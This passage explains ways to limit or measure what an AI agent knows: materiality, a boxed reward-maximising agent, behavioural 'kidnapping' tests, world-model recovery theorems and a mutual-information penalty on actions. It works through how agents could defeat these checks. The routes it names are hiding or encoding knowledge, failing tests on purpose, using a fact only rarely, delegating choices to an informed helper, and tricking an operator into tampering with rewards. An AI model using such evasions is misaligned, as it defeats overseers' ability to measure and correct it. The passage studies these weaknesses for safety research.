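If v is zero, the agent has no reason to look for the fact or to hide it. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) calls an observation *material* if making it unobservable would lower the agent's best expected payoff. In the box example, seeing the prize's location is material because without it the agent's best average score falls from 1 to 0.5. If both boxes held a prize, the agent would score 1 with or without the observation, so the observation would be immaterial.

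The delivery robot earned 12 points instead of 10 if it knew when each household was out. If the designers install a parcel locker at every house, the robot can deliver at any time and has nothing to gain from learning when people are out. The designers then don't have to measure what the robot knows.

Designers can sometimes establish that an observation is immaterial without knowing any of the payoffs. Carey uses causal influence diagrams, which show an agent's decisions, its payoff and the other relevant variables, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. Some patterns of arrows guarantee that an observation is immaterial. Researchers have a rule that finds every case in which the arrows alone can guarantee this for an agent that makes a single decision. They don't yet have a complete rule for agents that make several decisions, though Carey's thesis makes some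 progress toward one.

The guarantee holds only if the diagram is accurate. If the robot also earned points for speed, and empty driveways let it go faster, the hours would affect its score in a way the designers had left out. Even if the hours were immaterial to its current task, the robot might still learn them by chance, and they could become valuable when it got a new task.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes the most ambitious design of this type. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and gives it rewards. It tries to maximize its reward for the current episode only. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets nothing for any steps that remain. Anything it caused in the outside world would therefore happen too late to affect that episode's reward, so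 it gains nothing by seeking power there.

This argument fails if the agent is wrong about where its rewards come from. It might suppose that its reward is whatever number ends up stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits the agent's experience as well as the true one. The agent could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later change that number.

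Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favor theories that need little computer memory to predict what happens during an episode. The agent initially weights each theory in proportion to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory and β is a number between 0 and 1. A small β heavily favors theories in which the outside world can stay frozen until the door opens. This is also a kind of penalty, but it applies to the agent's beliefs rather than its reward, so the agent can't get more reward by evading it.

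Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually settles permanently on theories in which its actions can't affect its current rewards through the outside world. The proof assumes that the true theory is among those the agent considers, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that an accurate theory of the dangerous kind always needs more memory than the true one. They support the memory assumption with evidence that successful game-playing programs use more memory in larger environments, which is suggestive but doesn't prove it. The result also describes only the long run, and no real computer could run the algorithm.

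The theorem is about the agent's incentives, not its knowledge. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that there is an outside world without ever seeing it. They also acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, and to give correct ones only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They think this is tolerable because operators who discover a deception can adjust the system and try again. The sealed room makes power over the outside world worthless to the agent, but the agent still benefits from knowing what the operator finds convincing. It therefore has a reason to learn about human psychology, the subject that Kumar and Garrabrant most wanted to keep from an AI.

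## Can knowledge be measured by what an agent does?

Designers can't withhold every fact or make every fact worthless. But an agent that learns the target fact usually has to act on it to benefit from it. Designers could therefore measure the agent's knowledge by its actions alone, ignoring what it says and stores.

### Moving an agent at the last moment

Flint considered defining knowledge as whatever makes an agent's actions effective. In one of his examples, a computer has enough power to send a single message to a satellite. At first it doesn't know where the satellite is, and it has a fairly good chance of eventually succeeding wherever the satellite is. As it picks up signals, it settles on one position, after which it would fail if the satellite were anywhere else. So the more the computer learns, the more its success depends on the world being one particular way.

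Flint turned this into a test he calls kidnapping the agent. Researchers let an agent prepare in one environment, move it to a similar one at the last moment, and compare how well it does there with how well it would have done if it had started there. They repeat this for many similar environments. The worse the moved agent does by comparison, the more it had learned about the first environment. A go-kart that has planned for a right turn does badly if the track suddenly turns left. The earlier go-kart, which records its sensor data but never uses it, does equally well either way.

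In the two-box example, researchers could swap the boxes after the agent has seen the prize on the left. The agent then opens the left box and finds nothing, though it would have found the prize every time if the prize had been on the right when it looked. An ignorant agent finds the prize half the time in both cases. The test also works if the agent keeps the location in a secret code or a notebook, because the swap makes any record out of date.

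A behavioral test of knowledge doesn't work on an agent that looks again just before choosing, or that has a search engine or a helper to do the looking. Flint notes that a go-kart built for tracks that change shape would still fail the test if it relied on a model that took time to build. A penalized agent could avoid failing by keeping no such model and checking at the last moment.

Flint's own counterexample is a ship that maps a coastline and then sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depends on the map, so by this test the ship had no knowledge of the coastline. Yet anyone who had boarded the ship would have seen an accurate map. A commenter suggested that we call the map knowledge because we expect people to be able to read maps, so a definition would have to include the map's possible readers. Flint concluded that a good definition should cover knowledge that nobody uses, or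 else someone should explain why that is impossible.

### Recovering a probability from choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent's choices can reveal what it must have learned, even if nobody can see inside it. A *world model* here gives the probability of each possible next situation, for every situation and action.

Suppose a door sticks, and a push opens it with probability p. Researchers tell a robot to turn left or right, then push the door 50 times. If it turned left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it turned right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A robot trying to succeed will choose the likelier outcome, so researchers can tell from its turn which outcome is likelier.

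The number of openings, X, follows the binomial distribution, so turning left succeeds with probability

P(X ≤ k) = Σᵣ₌₀ᵏ C(50,r) pʳ(1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ʳ

where C(50,r) is the number of ways to choose which r of the 50 pushes open the door. Researchers can ask about every k from 0 to 50. When k is small, the robot should turn right, and when k is large, it should turn left. If p is 0.5, the best robot switches at k = 25. At k = 24, turning left succeeds 44 percent of the time and turning right 56 percent, and at k = 25 these figures are reversed. Researchers who see the switch at 25 divide it by 50 and estimate that p is 0.5.

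Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow a failure rate δ. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They also define a goal's depth, n, as the number of steps that the agent must complete in order. Each push counts as two steps, getting to the door and pushing it, then obtaining the specified result. With the opening turn, 50 pushes have a depth of 101. The error in the estimate p̂ then satisfies

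|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For n = 101, δ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the right-hand side is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075, so the estimate must lie between about 0.425 and 0.575. The bound is loose in this case. A wrong turn at k = 24 or 25 would lower the robot's chance of success from 56 to 44 percent, which is a failure rate of about 0.2. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 can't make that mistake, so it has to switch at exactly 25.

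The theorem also covers agents that fail often, if they can pursue long enough goals. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 needs to pursue goals of depth 901 for the same bound of 0.075 to hold.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them, but the procedure still worked well. At a depth of 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. These agents did plan with an internal model, which the procedure had no access to.

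An older result, the good regulator theorem, supposedly showed that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that a "model" in that theorem could be a rule that takes the same action in every state. Their own theorem requires a more substantial model, because the recovered probabilities are enough to simulate the environment.

### Where the guarantee stops

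The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, sees the state exactly, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. The conclusion is about information in the agent's behavior. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent plans with a world model or knows these probabilities in any deeper sense.

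The theorem also requires goals with several steps. A second theorem in the paper covers short-sighted agents, whose only goal is a result immediately after their first action. If every action opens the door with the same probability, then every action is equally good, whether that probability is 1 percent or 99 percent, so the agent's choices can't reveal it.

Rare events are another weakness. If a push opens the door one time in a thousand, the error bound at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. Even a perfect agent would bet on the door never opening in 50 pushes whenever p was below about 1.4 percent, so its choices would be the same whether the door opened once in a hundred pushes or never. This is a serious gap if the target fact concerns a rare event, such as a lapse in the overseers' attention.

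Several papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random, but only for failure rates below one half. An agent that chooses between the alternatives by tossing a coin has a failure rate of at most one half on these goals, and its choices reveal nothing about what it knows. The paper also shows that simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between the door opening r times in a row and staying shut s times in a row.

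His extension to agents that can't see the state exactly applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, and the agent can achieve them by making the right first choice and then moving at random. It might never find out that it has succeeded. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an ideal agent might not need to know anything about the hidden states. Designers would therefore have to write test goals about the target fact itself.

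*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) treats each choice as a bet and requires only a low *average* failure rate. If the better alternative succeeds 90 percent of the time and the other succeeds 10 percent, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 can make the wrong choice in at most about 11 percent of cases. If the chances are 55 and 45 percent, it can make the wrong choice more than half the time. So choices reveal the most about an agent's knowledge when a wrong choice would greatly reduce its chance of success. Nayebi adds that no such theorem can prove that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test.

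*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that isn't told which task or environment it is in. Any world model it has must be in its memory, because no task description supplies the information. This is closer to the basement case, where the agent has to find out for itself which of two houses it is in.

Harwood and colleagues find the either-or goals unnatural and prefer to ask what an agent must know to maximize a single ordinary reward. A delivery robot, for example, never has to bet on how often a door will open. If designers test it with such bets, success may affect its reward only through the penalty on its measured knowledge, and the robot would then have a reason to fail.

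### An agent that fails on purpose

Suppose the robot knows that the door opens half the time, but chooses as it would if the chance were one in ten. It switches at k = 5 instead of k = 25, so researchers estimate that p is about 0.1. When they ask about k = 20, it chooses an alternative with a 10 percent chance of success over one with a 90 percent chance. At k = 5 its choice is almost certain to fail, so its failure rate is nearly 1 and the bound places no limit on the error in the estimate.

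Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may underestimate what an agent knows if the agent performs badly, for instance because it plans badly. They also describe a version that recovers an agent's own beliefs, accurate or not, if the agent acts nearly optimally given those beliefs. That assumption fails here too, because the robot believes p is 0.5 but acts as if p were 0.1.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that when an agent falls short on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same choices look competent. For the robot, that would be a world in which the door opens one time in ten. Researchers who see only the robot's choices therefore can't tell whether it is mistaken or pretending.

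They also question whether any realistic agent meets the original condition. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent that chooses by its current state alone will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore certify one probability at a time. They ask the agent a series of either-or questions about a single event, and certify its knowledge of that event if the answers fit the true probability closely enough. For a depth of 100, a failure rate of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.5, their formula limits the error to about 0.037, half the earlier bound.

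In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door where their method had certified the agent's knowledge. The agent usually took a nearly ideal route to both. When they put a pen and paper in places that had failed certification, the agent wandered and often got stuck in loops.

A certificate is good evidence that an agent knows something, but the lack of one is poor evidence of ignorance. Lu and colleagues make no claim about uncertified events, since an agent might perform badly because it plans badly, not because its model is wrong. An agent that failed deliberately would produce the same result. The method also needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, as a reference.

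The imitation argument applies to actions as well as answers. An agent can fail a separate test without losing task reward, but it loses reward when it fails at its work, so designers might do better to measure the work itself.

### A penalty on using a fact

For this measure, K is the mutual information between the target fact X and the agent's action A. The agent then maximizes

R − λI(X;A)

The economist Christopher Sims used this kind of limit on information to model people who can't pay attention to everything that affects their choices, and called the theory *rational inattention*. Naftali Tishby and Daniel Polani, and separately Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, developed theories of decision-making in which an agent weighs reward against the information it must process. Their mathematics shows what an agent under this penalty would do, although none of them was trying to keep an agent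 ignorant.

In the two-box example, let q be the probability that the agent opens the box with the prize. If it treats left and right alike, its choice carries 1 − H(q) bits about the location, where

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Its score is therefore

q − λ[1 − H(q)]

To find the best q, we set the slope of this expression to zero:

1 − λ log₂[q/(1 − q)] = 0, so q/(1 − q) = 2^(1/λ)

With λ at 0.8, the right-hand side is 2^1.25, or about 2.38, and q is about 0.70. The agent therefore does best by opening the correct box about 70 percent of the time. This uses about 0.12 bits and scores about 0.61, as with the earlier partial clue. The table gives the best choice for each penalty used earlier.

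| λ (points per bit) | Chance of opening the correct box | Bits used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | nearly 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 52% | 0.001 | 0.51 |

When knowledge is measured by what the agent does, a heavier penalty makes the agent use less of its knowledge, whereas it made the agent conceal that knowledge when hiding was possible. But the penalty gives the agent no reason to forget what it knows. The agent that chooses correctly 70 percent of the time might know exactly where the prize is and open the wrong box on purpose the other 30 percent of the time.

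### Why the hiding place doesn't matter

Let Z be everything the agent can consult when it chooses, including its memory, its notes and the replies from its tools. The agent works out its action from Z, perhaps with some random choices of its own. By the data-processing inequality,

I(X;A) ≤ I(X;Z)

So the agent's actions can't contain more information about the fact than the agent has available. If its choices contain 0.12 bits about the fact, Z must contain at least that much, even if every probe has failed to find it.

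The designers also need to know that the agent can't benefit from the fact while its actions show nothing. Suppose I(X;A) is zero. The agent then takes each action equally often whatever the fact is, so its average reward is

Σₐ P(a) Σₓ P(x) R(x,a)

where R(x,a) is the reward for action a when the fact is x. This is an average of what the agent would get by always taking one particular action, and an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers in it. An agent that knew nothing could pick that best action and do at least as well. So the fact can improve the agent's own choices only if it affects them, and I(X;A) is then above zero.

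A comment on Flint's definition of knowledge illustrates the same idea with a medieval smith. If he can't distinguish two kinds of iron, he has to treat them the same way. If someone hands him a paper marked with a different symbol for each kind, he can treat them differently. The effect on the iron is the same whether he read the symbol, remembered it or decoded it.

Measuring knowledge by what an agent does blocks several ways of evading the penalty. An agent that feigns ignorance in an interview, stores the location in an unreadable code or looks it up in a notebook still has to open a box. If it opens the correct one every time, its choices carry 1 bit, and at λ = 0.8 it scores 0.2. Harwood and colleagues describe an early theorem with a similar lesson, which relates how much uncertainty a controller can remove from a system in one step to the controller's mutual information with that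 system.

Designers must measure each of the agent's tasks separately, though, for the same reason that a probe shouldn't pool delivery and cleaning rounds. If they tell the agent to open the box with the prize on half the days and the empty box on the others, I(X;A) over all the days will be zero even if the agent uses the prize's location every time. Averaging the results for each kind of day gives I(X;A|T), the information the action provides about the fact when the task, T, is known. In this example, it is 1 bit. This measure is reliable only if it also accounts for everything else that affects which action is best.

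### What the penalty costs and misses

An agent that knows the target fact but hasn't used it yet gets a reading of zero. Flint's mapmakers would also get zero if we counted only how they steered the ship, but drawing the map is an action too, and counting it would reveal their knowledge of the coast. An AI that has learned how to deceive its overseers and is waiting for an opportunity leaves no such trace. Many people who want to limit an agent's knowledge are worried about this case, and a penalty that depends on the agent's actions comes too late if the first use does the damage.

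Occasional use of the location is also hard to detect. Suppose the agent uses the location in one round out of 100 and guesses in the rest. It is right 50.5 percent of the time, which amounts to about 0.00007 bits per round if the designers can't tell which round was different. Over 100 rounds, it gains 0.5 points and loses about 0.006 to the penalty. If the designers could identify that round, they would measure a full bit and take away 0.8 points, more than the agent gained.

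The number of bits also doesn't reflect how much a fact matters. Even a fact as important as whether anyone is watching an AI can take only one bit. If the prize were worth 100 points, knowing its location would gain the agent 50 points on average, but the penalty for using that knowledge would still be 0.8.

The penalty also falls on useful work. When a delivery robot knocks, gets no answer and leaves the parcel in the shed, its action reveals that the household is out. To avoid the penalty, the robot would have to do the same thing whether or not someone answered. Designers could exempt such cases by counting only what the action reveals beyond the result of the knock, but they would then have to list every legitimate source of information and record what the robot learned from each.

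The overseer must also know the target fact. To estimate I(X;A), the overseer has to compare what the agent does when the prize is on the left with what it does when the prize is on the right. This is easy if the overseer hides the prize, but harder if the target is the contents of one real basement, which don't vary from day to day. The overseer would then have to use other houses or a simulation, where the agent might behave differently. If the target fact is dangerous to know, someone still has to know it to check whether the agent does.

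Even then, estimates from a small number of runs tend to be too high, as they are for an agent's memory. An agent that chooses between two boxes at random will appear to use about 0.04 bits of information on average in 20 runs, and about 0.007 bits in 100. A robot with thousands of possible routes would need far more runs, unless the designers could calculate the information directly from its rules for choosing.

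### Letting someone else choose

The proof that the agent can't benefit in secret covers only the agent's own choices. If the agent always lets the silent helper described earlier open a box, it gives the same instruction wherever the prize is. Its action then carries zero bits about the prize's location, but the agent still scores 1.

| What the agent does | Correct box | Bits in the agent's action | Score at λ = 0.8 |
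|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Uses a memory, code or note every time | 100% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Opens the box that a helper names | 100% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Uses what it knows only as much as is worthwhile | 70% | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Always lets an informed helper choose | 100% | 0 | 1 |

In the proof, the reward depends only on the fact and the agent's action. With the helper, the agent takes the same action in every run, and the reward depends on what the helper does next. As in Armstrong's example of the two buttons, the measure covers one agent and treats the other as part of its surroundings.

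Delegation can improve the agent's score even if the helper isn't very good. The agent can score at most about 0.61 alone, so a helper that is right 61 percent of the time is good enough if commissioning it takes no points off the score. If commissioning it takes off 0.1 points, the helper has to be right about 71 percent of the time. A perfect helper is worth using if the deduction is below about 0.39 points. A heavier penalty on knowledge makes delegation more attractive because it lowers what the agent can score alone. At λ = 8, a perfect helper is worth using for a deduction of up to 0.49 points.

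Designers could count the helper's actions too, or measure which box ends up open, regardless of who opened it. Either method would give 1 bit, but the second would also penalize the agent if a passer-by knew where the prize was and opened the box first.
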